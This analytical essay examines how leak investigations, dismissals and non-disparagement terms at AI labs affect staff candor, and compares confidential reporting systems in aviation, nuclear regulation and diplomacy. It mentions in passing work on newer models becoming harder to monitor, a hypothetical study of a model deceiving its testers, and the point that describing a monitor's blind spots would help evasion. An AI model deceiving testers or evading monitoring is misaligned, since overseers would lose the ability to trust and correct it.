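Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on October 8 as a letter to the OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. They deny being the source of the Astra article and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on getting companies to limit hard-to-monitor designs. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a leaker can misjudge the effect of a story.

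They then respond to the reasons each says OpenAI gave. The table combines the letter with their posts on X, which NPR and Forlini quote.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing | His messages to METR and the policy in force on each date |
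| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and top executives knew of the work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Her requests to the IT department, the access logs and her message to the executive |

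Korbak says nobody put the reason in writing or told him which messages were the problem. The three also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo. They say the company never raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

Their larger complaint is that the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, have made colleagues still at OpenAI afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They argue that if conduct that was acceptable last month can now end a career, everyone is "left guessing where the line is." They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

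OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In a memo that OpenAI says it sent to staff the day before the letter came out, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations.

That agreement is slightly at odds with the company's claim that the three broke "clear policies", since there was no need to ask for clarity if it was already clear how staff could work with outside safety groups. But both can be true, because a company may have a clear rule against sharing certain information and still have no settled procedure for an investigation like METR's.

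### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't published the policies it says the three broke, described what they shared, or said who received it, so outsiders have only the company's word that the violations were serious. OpenAI may have good reasons for this. Employers rarely discuss personnel matters in detail, partly because of the risk of a lawsuit, and a full description of a leaked secret would spread it further.

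The researchers haven't published the messages or approvals that would support their account either, and they may no longer have access to them. Balesni says he believes he and the others lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, but the letter contains no direct evidence that this was the motive.

By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them for it. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people simply for holding such views, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because dismissing 394 people would cripple a company. A manager who resented the letter would have to pick a few people, and might have picked Wang for coining the term "pacing".

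Both accounts could also be partly true. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in people who caused it less trouble. Even a full set of documents might not resolve this, because the answer depends on how OpenAI would have treated someone else who broke the same rule.

The claim that colleagues are now afraid could be true regardless of who was right, because staff react to what they believe happened. If the three did something flagrant but only a small group knows what, a blameless researcher may still conclude that talking to METR is dangerous. The letter doesn't quote any frightened colleagues or give their number, and the people who wrote it had left the company a week earlier. They presumably still had friends there, but those friends may have been the people most upset by the dismissals.

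Even if they frightened no one, the dismissals also reduced candor by removing people who knew enough to object. OpenAI lost one person who was investigating why its newest models had become harder to monitor, and another who was negotiating with rivals about the problem. Whoever takes over their work will need time to learn as much.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the shared document

OpenAI had already had a very similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, for allegedly leaking information. The details come mostly from him, as thezvi's *OpenAI #8* pointed out when they became public that June.

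Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached AGI, and had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said that sharing ideas like this was normal at the time and that he had first removed a sensitive detail. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in the version he sent, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

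He also described an earlier conflict over internal candor. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and he gave it to some board members after a security incident. He said this angered the company's leaders and led to a formal warning, and that he was later told the memo was why he was dismissed instead of warned again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

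If his account is right, OpenAI punished him partly for being candid with its board, and the document he sent outside was a convenient reason. If the company's account is right, he broke a confidentiality rule and would have lost his job whatever he thought of its security. Other employees couldn't tell which account was true, so the safest course for them was to avoid both sharing documents outside the company and being candid with the board.

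In both the 2024 and 2026 cases, a safety researcher shared work with outside experts and said that he had removed the sensitive parts and thought such sharing was normal. OpenAI could argue that after 2024 everyone on its safety teams must have known it was risky. The researchers could argue that the rule must be unclear if careful people misjudged it twice in three years.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

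OpenAI also used contracts to control what people said after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

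Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company dropped the requirement and began releasing former employees from it. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged putting similar terms in some severance agreements, and it also released the people who had signed them.

These agreements affected internal candor indirectly, since they didn't forbid anyone from arguing with a manager. A researcher has more influence in an argument if her managers know she could resign in protest and publicly explain why, and the agreements took that influence away. They also kept the people who stayed from learning why several safety researchers had left, so each might have assumed she was alone in her doubts.

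Dropping the agreements made exposure more likely, because people who leave can now describe what they heard. An executive might therefore be more guarded in front of someone who looks likely to resign. Whether this has happened at OpenAI is unknown, but it would be a drawback of a change that most people would call an improvement.

### Limits on publishing risk research

Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left two months later and wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024).

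The complaint came up again later among OpenAI's economists. Researcher Tom Cunningham told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central, which cites an article in WIRED. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected this in an internal memo, arguing that a company that builds AI has to act on hard problems as well as publish research about them.

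The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, had tightened its controls on information. It had introduced stricter vetting of papers, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI.

Publication rules control official releases, not leaks, but they can still affect what colleagues tell each other. Researchers build their careers on papers, and one who expects the communications team to block a study of how a model deceives its testers, for example, may choose another subject. Her colleagues then never learn what the study would have found. But a company that reviews papers strictly can more safely let staff write bluntly in internal drafts, so a publication limit alone doesn't show that internal discussion has suffered. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Cunningham all spoke as they were leaving or afterward, and people who were content with the review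 process had no reason to write about it.

### Restricted access, monitoring and investigations

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, partly out of fear of foreign spies and after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. Under a policy it called "information tenting", only people cleared for a project could know about it. Staff developing its o1 reasoning model could discuss it in shared offices only with others who had clearance. OpenAI also kept some systems offline and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

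Tenting could make people inside the tent more candid, since they know exactly who is listening. But it also leaves fewer people who know enough to object. Suppose a project has a flaw that each informed colleague has a 2% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 98% if 200 people are informed, but only 33% if 20 are.

Greater candor in a smaller group can't make up for the loss of readers. If only 30% of those who notice the flaw would speak up in the group of 200, the chance that somebody raises it is 70%. In the group of 20, the chance is only 30%, even if 90% of those who notice would speak up. These numbers are invented, and they assume that everyone is equally good at spotting the flaw. If the 20 are the experts and the other 180 would have skimmed the document, the lab loses much less by excluding them.

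Restricting projects to cleared staff also prevents people from comparing notes. A researcher who sees a model behave oddly can't ask a friend on another team whether his model does the same, because she isn't allowed to tell him about hers. If she asks for him to be cleared, she has to explain why, which means raising her suspicion formally before she knows whether it has a basis.

Some security measures do almost no harm to candor. The stricter protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 included requiring a second person's approval for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Employees can argue against a release without a copy of the weights. The harm comes from restricting access to documents, test results and discussions, as Facebook did with its Integrity groups after 2021.

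Monitoring and investigations target people who already have access. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Security staff gave it a published article, and it searched internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information and identified who had access to it. Meta, where an executive had threatened to dismiss leakers, said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 people for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. AI companies also monitor staff for other reasons. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had told staff who train its Grok chatbot to install activity-tracking software for the stated purpose of managing their work.

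An investigation that starts from the text of a leaked message leads first to the person who wrote it. The author is often the least likely leaker, since people seldom leak messages with their own names on them, but she is the easiest person to find, and her opinions are now on record. Where leaks are investigated this way, anyone who writes a frank post takes a small risk of later having to explain it to the security team.

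People who only read the post also face a risk, and a smaller channel doesn't remove it. At the earlier leak rate of 0.1% per reader, a post to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of leaking, and an investigator would then have 1,000 suspects. A post to 20 people has only a 2% chance of leaking, but there would be only 20 suspects. If each suspect is equally likely to be singled out, a reader's chance of being singled out is about one in 1,600 for the large channel and one in 1,000 for the small one. Moving a discussion into a small group therefore protects the author much better than it protects her readers, who might prefer never to have received the message.

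### The employer's case

OpenAI defended its decision by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The argument behind this claim is serious and rests partly on candor.

A lab can protect its secrets by letting few people see them or by trusting many people to keep them. At a lab that takes the second approach, thousands of people can read about an unfinished model or a failed test because their employer believes they won't pass it on. If breaking that trust has no consequences, managers will stop extending it, and everyone will lose access because of a few leakers. Dismissing three people may therefore harm internal discussion less than locking the channels everyone else uses. Anyone who objects to both measures has to propose another way to protect the secrets.

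Some of those secrets would be dangerous if they leaked. A method that makes models much more capable could help a hostile government or a rival with weaker safeguards. Criminals could use details of how agents broke into a company until other companies had fixed the same weaknesses. A precise description of what a monitoring system misses would help people evade it. Aschenbrenner himself thought OpenAI protected its secrets far too poorly.

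A researcher who means well and removes the details she considers sensitive can still leak something harmful, because she may not know what a specialist could infer from the rest. If 100 people each decide alone whether a secret is harmless, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is a 63% chance that at least one will share it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The curse is a reason to have one person or committee decide for everyone, and to enforce the decision even against people who acted in good faith.

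Outside oversight also depends on discipline. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which a company will find easier to offer if information reaches them only through agreed channels, on terms its security team has approved. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, at length. Bullock said on X that he knew of no law that protects sharing information with private safety organisations and that probably none should, but that this did not make the dismissals right.

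These are good reasons to have rules and enforce them, but much weaker reasons to keep the grounds for a dismissal vague. If OpenAI wants its remaining staff to trust that they can speak freely as long as they respect confidentiality, the staff need to know that it really fired their colleagues for breaching confidentiality.

### Unclear rules and harsh penalties

The three researchers' argument about having to guess where the line is has a long history in American free-speech law. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), the Supreme Court held that vague laws make people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear laws would. The Court based this on reasoning, not data, and no study seems to have tested it on an AI lab's confidentiality rules.

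A vague rule can lead a researcher to share less than a clear but stricter one if dismissal would be a large enough loss to her. Suppose she can share between 0 and 10 units of detail with an outside evaluator. Each unit is worth 1 to her, and losing her job would be a loss of 20. If a clear rule allows 4 units, she shares 4. Now suppose the rule is vague, and she thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10. The average limit is now 6, but she stops at 2, because each unit beyond that adds a one in eight chance of dismissal, an expected loss of 2.5 for a gain of 1.

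The result depends on the penalty. If the company only gave her a warning, and she counted this as a loss of 4, her expected loss from each extra unit would be 0.5, so she would share everything and find out where the limit was. Vague rules are therefore tolerable at a workplace that corrects people gently, but very restrictive at one that dismisses them without notice. OpenAI says that the three broke its policies repeatedly. What their colleagues should conclude depends heavily on whether it warned them after the first time, which OpenAI has not said publicly.

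A strict rule can also be worse than a vague one. If the company clearly forbade all contact with outsiders, she would share nothing. The researchers' argument supports a clear rule over a vague one only when the two are about equally strict.

The example so far concerns candor with outsiders. Internal candor suffers too only if staff are unsure what kind of act the company punished. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Employees who believe her will be careful about both, while those who believe OpenAI will be careful with outsiders but keep arguing with their managers. The same three departures therefore raise k, the internal penalty for speaking in the earlier model, only for employees who believe Wang.

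### Whether the response did more harm than the leak

At OpenAI, the dismissals became public a month after the Astra article appeared on September 1. If the prospect of more leaks had silenced staff, they should have become guarded in September. But Korbak and colleagues write that people could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. By their account, the company's response, rather than the leak, changed the culture, even though the leak was damaging and concerned the subject they worked on.

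The researchers are hardly neutral, and they may have underrated how careful less senior colleagues had already become. An investigation was also under way at some point before October, and staff may have known about it. Still, the contrast with Anthropic fits their account. After Amodei's memo leaked in March, reporters learned of no dismissals, and the company seems to have kept encouraging staff to argue with him on Slack. The comparison is weak because the two companies had different leaders and different leaks, but neither case suggests that a leak alone did as much harm as the researchers attribute to the dismissals.

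Punishment could also lead to more of the leaks labs most dislike. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside organisations under their own names, and the company could find out what they had sent. An employee who saw what happened to them, and still thinks outsiders should know about a problem, may decide an anonymous call to a reporter is safer.

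## Confidential reporting and dissent channels in other fields

Some employers have tried to give worried employees a better option than calling a reporter. American pilots can admit a mistake to an agency that can't punish them, nuclear engineers can have a panel review their objections, and diplomats can write directly to the secretary of state's staff. These are protected channels, which promise confidentiality, anonymity or freedom from punishment to people who raise concerns.

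### How NASA handles pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountainside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the same mountain, according to the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. That airline warned its own crews, but nobody warned other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA adds that the airline, United, had reported the incident, but the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it didn't know what to do with the information.

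The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no such power, took over in April 1976, and the FAA still pays most of the cost, as SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024) explains. A report now goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened and sends the form only to NASA. Her name and phone number are on a detachable strip.
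2. NASA's staff check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, they send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators. These reports still carry the names.
3. Analysts read the remaining reports and may phone the sender with questions.
4. They stamp the strip with the date and return it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They aim to remove all identifying details within 72 hours unless they need to ask her something.
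5. They add selected reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

NASA keeps the name of a report's sender only long enough to ask questions. Investigators can't question the sender of an anonymous tip, and a signed memo permanently identifies its author.

The sender also gets some immunity. The FAA can't use her report against her. If it learns about her mistake another way, such as through radar, it can still record a violation but won't fine her or suspend her license. To qualify, she must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, according to NASA (2021). The policy excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence.

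NASA has collected more than 1.4 million reports and issued more than 6,000 alerts. In 2017 it received 94,302 reports, about 1,800 a week. NASA says it has never revealed a sender's identity. Outsiders can't fully check this, but a pilot who lost her license because of a breach would have good reason to complain publicly.

These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, but they are a poor measure of candor. A pilot who suspects that radar caught her flying at the wrong altitude has a selfish reason to file. NASA also receives copies of reports made to separate airline and air traffic programs, so the total can rise without anyone becoming more willing to admit mistakes. How the reports were used is better evidence of their value. AOPA credits the reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

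### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 1997 its aviation regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under freedom of information law. The airlines protested, and the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

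This is some of the most direct evidence that exposure makes people report less, but it consists of only two annual figures. Pilots who stopped reporting may have feared press coverage, prosecution or both. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) notes that prosecutors could also use pilots' reports before the law changed.

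In 2000 the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers didn't report their mistakes. Parliament took up the problem and unanimously changed the law in 2001. Controllers and pilots now had to report incidents and could be fined for not reporting them. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offence to break their confidentiality.

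At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, only the incident investigators know who sent a report. They may tell management who it was in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the controller's competence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Management can then require retraining, but not as a punishment.

Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new reporting system and 980 in its first year. These figures come from a 2003 account by Peter Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation, as summarized in the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). But reports of "losses of separation", in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50.

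Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, and that increase is a better guide to candor than the much larger rise in total reports, because a loss of separation may well be the controller's own mistake. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned losses of separation, so more than 900 of the new ones covered events that controllers had hardly reported before. These included radio failures and aircraft that departed from their instructions, which a controller can report without admitting any fault.

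Even the threefold rise had several possible causes besides confidentiality and immunity:

- Reporting became compulsory.
- Managers wrote to every controller to support the new system, and investigators briefed them on it.
- Naviair set up a department with six investigators, who told each controller when they had received her report and what they had concluded.
- Controllers could report from any computer.
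- Pilots had to report too. If a controller's mistake brought two aircraft too close, she kept her immunity only if she reported it herself, and she had to assume that a pilot would.

The last change could produce more reports without making anyone feel safer, because it made silence riskier.

Pilots' reports are a useful comparison because pilots already had a voluntary reporting system before the 2001 law. Their reports rose by more than 75% in the law's first two years, but they may have started from an unusually low level. If reports had fallen by half after the 1997 disclosure and stayed there, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of their 1996 level. Much of the rise could therefore have been a recovery from the effects of the disclosure.

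The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports from all sources in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, air traffic controllers' incident reports fell by half after prosecutors took three controllers to court, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. The case concerned a 1998 incident at Amsterdam in which a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff because a tug was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them, so prosecution was apparently enough to deter reporting even without a penalty.

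Dekker and Laursen write that reports generally increase when a reporting system becomes confidential, and drop sharply or stop when a court threatens to expose the people who file them. Some of their evidence for the increase comes from Nørbjerg's work on Denmark, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

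Pilots and controllers mostly report events. Disagreeing with a decision is harder to do confidentially, because colleagues may recognise whose argument it is.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a formal process for handling staff disagreements. According to an NRC history, it began around 1976, apparently because some staff had been raising technical concerns in public.

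Staff can object to a draft through a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which must state the position, why she disagrees and what could go wrong if the agency ignores her. NRC (2023) sets these time goals for handling it:

| Stage | What happens | Goal in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A program manager checks that the dispute qualifies | 10 |
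| Informal settlement | The dissenter and the decision-maker may try to agree | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | Usually three experts, one from the dissenter's own list if she provides one | 10 |
| Panel report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager accepts or rejects the objection and gives written reasons | 30 |

The whole process should therefore take 135 working days, or about six months. An employee who loses has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The agency aims to decide an appeal within another 77 working days.

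The panel's chair normally comes from a different office, and the panel isn't allowed to consider the dissenter's motives. But its recommendations aren't binding, and the head of the office that issued the disputed document usually makes the decision.

Access to the papers is restricted while the case is open. Afterwards the agency asks the dissenter whether she wants it to consider publishing the file, and she can ask for her name to be removed. Management makes the final decision, though a freedom of information request could still force a release. She can also ask a manager to submit an unsigned opinion for her and pass messages between her and the panel, but the process doesn't accept opinions if nobody knows who wrote them.

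### Fear of retaliation at the NRC

In 1994, 25% of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who answered a survey thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favorable, and 40% did not. Some called filing one "suicidal to your career". In later surveys, the proportion who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though it barely changed after 2009. These figures come from an internal study of reprisals that the agency released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

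In the 2015 survey, about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use one of the two formal processes, and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% cited fear of negative consequences. So about 12% of employees said fear would keep them from using a system designed to protect them. The real figure may be higher, because undecided employees weren't asked why they were unsure.

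Formal complaints were much rarer. The NRC counted about five reports of reprisal in three years. Reprisals may have been rarer than staff feared, or those who suffered them may have been afraid to complain. A 2010 audit by the agency's inspector general found that several people had received lower performance ratings just after filing non-concurrences, but it couldn't show that the filings were the reason.

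The study also surveyed people who had used the processes. The NRC blacked out most of these results because there were so few respondents that readers might identify them, but an unredacted copy leaked. According to Utility Dive, it showed that everyone who answered the 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* is highly critical of the agency but warns that "everyone" could have been a single person. The leak gave the public weak evidence about retaliation and made it easier to identify people who had been promised confidentiality.

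In March 2026 the NRC revised its Differing Views Program to spend less time on each disagreement (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). A quicker answer is more useful to someone trying to influence a decision, but a hurried panel might miss the flaw that person noticed.

Staff also have a new reason to expect that people outside the agency will see their objections. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency to hand over non-concurrences for an inquiry into its sweeping changes to safety rules. Anyone who objects to a draft must now consider that senators may read the objection. That could discourage some employees and encourage others who think their managers aren't listening. Three serving officials had already spoken anonymously to reporters, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, so a formal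 channel evidently doesn't satisfy everyone.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, after many diplomats complained that leaders had ignored their doubts about the Vietnam War. An employee sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the secretary of state. That office passes the message to the secretary and other senior officials, and must normally send the writer a substantive reply within 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals against employees who use the channel.

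*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that try to resolve it, and recommends the second kind for a government AI project. The Dissent Channel mainly informs leaders, since it has no expert panel and no appeals process.

The ban on reprisals did not protect an early dissenter. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a dissent signed by about 20 colleagues. It condemned the US government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had Blood removed from his post.

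Three more recent messages became public in different ways.

In June 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and The New York Times soon obtained their memo. John Kerry, the secretary of state, called it an important statement and met some of the signers. He had also argued for more military pressure on Syria, so the leak helped his side of the debate, but President Obama still didn't order the strikes.

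In January 2017 diplomats drafted a protest against President Trump's ban on travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries. The draft circulated among embassies, gathered about 1,000 signatures and reached the press before anyone formally submitted it. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said the diplomats "should either get with the program or they can go". Courts blocked the ban within days and the administration later rewrote it, but there is no sign that the dissent was the reason.

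Gathering that many signatures makes a dissent harder to ignore, but every extra reader also makes a leak more likely.

In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul sent a cable through the State Department's dissent channel, warning that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urging Washington to speed up evacuations. The Wall Street Journal reported on the cable in August, four days after Kabul fell. When a House committee demanded the text in 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken at first refused. The department argued that employees would stop using the channel frankly if they expected others to read their messages, and it offered a briefing and a summary instead. After the committee's chairman threatened to hold Blinken in contempt, the department let members read the cable with the names hidden.

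### Did leaks weaken the Dissent Channel?

The department's argument deserves some skepticism, because leaks haven't ended serious dissent. The Kabul diplomats wrote their cable after two famous leaks. Other diplomats sent dissents about the war in Gaza in autumn 2023, only months after members of Congress had read the Kabul cable, and some of those dissents also reached the press.

But these dissents were about war, and in Kabul the writers' own safety was at stake, so v, the value of speaking in the earlier model, was very high. A diplomat with a modest doubt about a trade agreement might still decide that writing isn't worth the risk. The department doesn't regularly publish how many messages it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether dissents of that kind became rarer.

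There is little evidence that leaks gave the messages more influence over policy, either. Publicity helped the Syria signers get a meeting with Kerry, but it didn't get them the strikes they wanted. The Kabul leak came too late to affect the decisions the cable was about, though it gave Congress evidence that officials had been warned. Messages that never leaked may have changed more minds, but we would be unlikely to hear about them.

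Leaks may also have changed who uses the channel. People who want publicity now know that a dissent can attract it, and those who want a private hearing may go to a senior official instead. The 2017 protest was more like a petition than confidential advice.

### Which features seem to help

The evidence supports sending reports to someone who can't punish the sender, but that person doesn't have to work for another organisation. NASA is separate from the FAA and the airlines, whereas Naviair's investigators work for the same company as the controllers, and reports still rose. The NRC offers less separation, since the head of the office that made the disputed decision usually rules on the objection. This may be one reason for the lingering fear there, though people challenging their agency's judgment might be nervous under any system.

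Removing names also seems to help, especially with admissions of fault. The theory predicted that exposure would suppress admissions more than warnings, and the fall in Danish reports after 1997 is consistent with this. Removing names works less well for dissent, because the content can reveal who wrote it. If only two engineers understand a valve, readers of an unsigned memo about it can guess that one of them was the author.

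The case for requiring a reply is weaker. NASA receives huge numbers of reports even though most senders get little more than a receipt, but it can also offer them immunity. A dissenter's main reward is the chance to change a decision, so a reasoned reply should matter more to her. Naviair's experience fits this, since it concluded that without useful feedback, staff would see reporting as "paper-pushing". No one has tested the effect of replies separately from Denmark's other changes.

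Clear limits on immunity may matter as well. New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to act only against recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this made many people in aviation think twice before reporting, according to the Global Aviation Information Network.

### When more reports don't mean more candor

The Finnish transport agency Traficom says in *Reporting culture* that most reports in a well-developed reporting culture concern minor events. A surge of minor reports can therefore be a good sign, but it can also hide continued silence about serious mistakes.

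A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Danish reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. The regulator had campaigned against the problem and took the decline as an improvement. It was probably right, because reporting in general remained high, but reports could also have fallen because pilots had grown tired of filing them.

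The best way to tell whether people have become more candid is to compare their reports with an independent record of what happened. Suppose radar shows that aircraft came too close 60 times in one year and controllers reported 45 of those cases, or 75%. The next year radar shows 30 cases and controllers report 27, or 90%. Controllers have become more candid even though the number of reports fell by 40%. There is no independent record of the objections that engineers or diplomats decided not to send, so the number of dissents can't be checked in the same way.

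## Channels and norms open to AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give staff some kind of protected channel for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has published its policy in full and Anthropic has published part of its policy, but Google DeepMind has not published one.

### What the labs promise

OpenAI (2026) says it has run an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. It published its first policy in October 2024. According to Transformer, insiders had complained that July that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied.

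OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules. Investigators aim to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model could cause harm, for example because of a gap in testing. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already handling it. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for finishing it.

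A gentler process makes sense for many doubts about a model, since a researcher who wants a better test may not want anyone investigated. But under that process she has less right to an answer than someone who reports a false expense claim.

OpenAI treats both leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who moves a frank conversation to a private messaging app to keep it from leaking may therefore be breaking the rules.

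Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for incidents, a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. Reports of breaches go to the executive in charge of the policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which helps people who don't want to accuse anyone. Anthropic also has a broader whistleblowing policy for other misconduct but keeps it internal.

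Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which lists several ways to report a concern and forbids retaliation.

### What outside assessors found lacking

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a whistleblowing system. It used public documents and the companies' own survey answers.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
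|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The differences in the overall scores are too small to mean much. For example, OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although under its policy compliance staff can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. Full marks for that one feature would raise its overall score to about 5.6.

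The scores of 0 for checking whether the system works matter more. The index found no sign that any of the three companies measures how often people who report concerns face retaliation, or has an outsider certify the system. It gives 0 wherever it finds no information, so the companies may do some of this privately. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system, but AIWI had no details of what the company would measure. Without published results, employees have to judge the channel by what colleagues say about it.

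The index also looks for an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and it cites no such survey for these three companies. Even a good result could mislead, because at a lab with 5,000 staff, of whom 100 test models for danger, 98% could agree even if every tester disagreed. The index treats few leaks as a good sign too, on the grounds that the company must be dealing with problems internally, but leaks can also be rare because staff fear an investigation.

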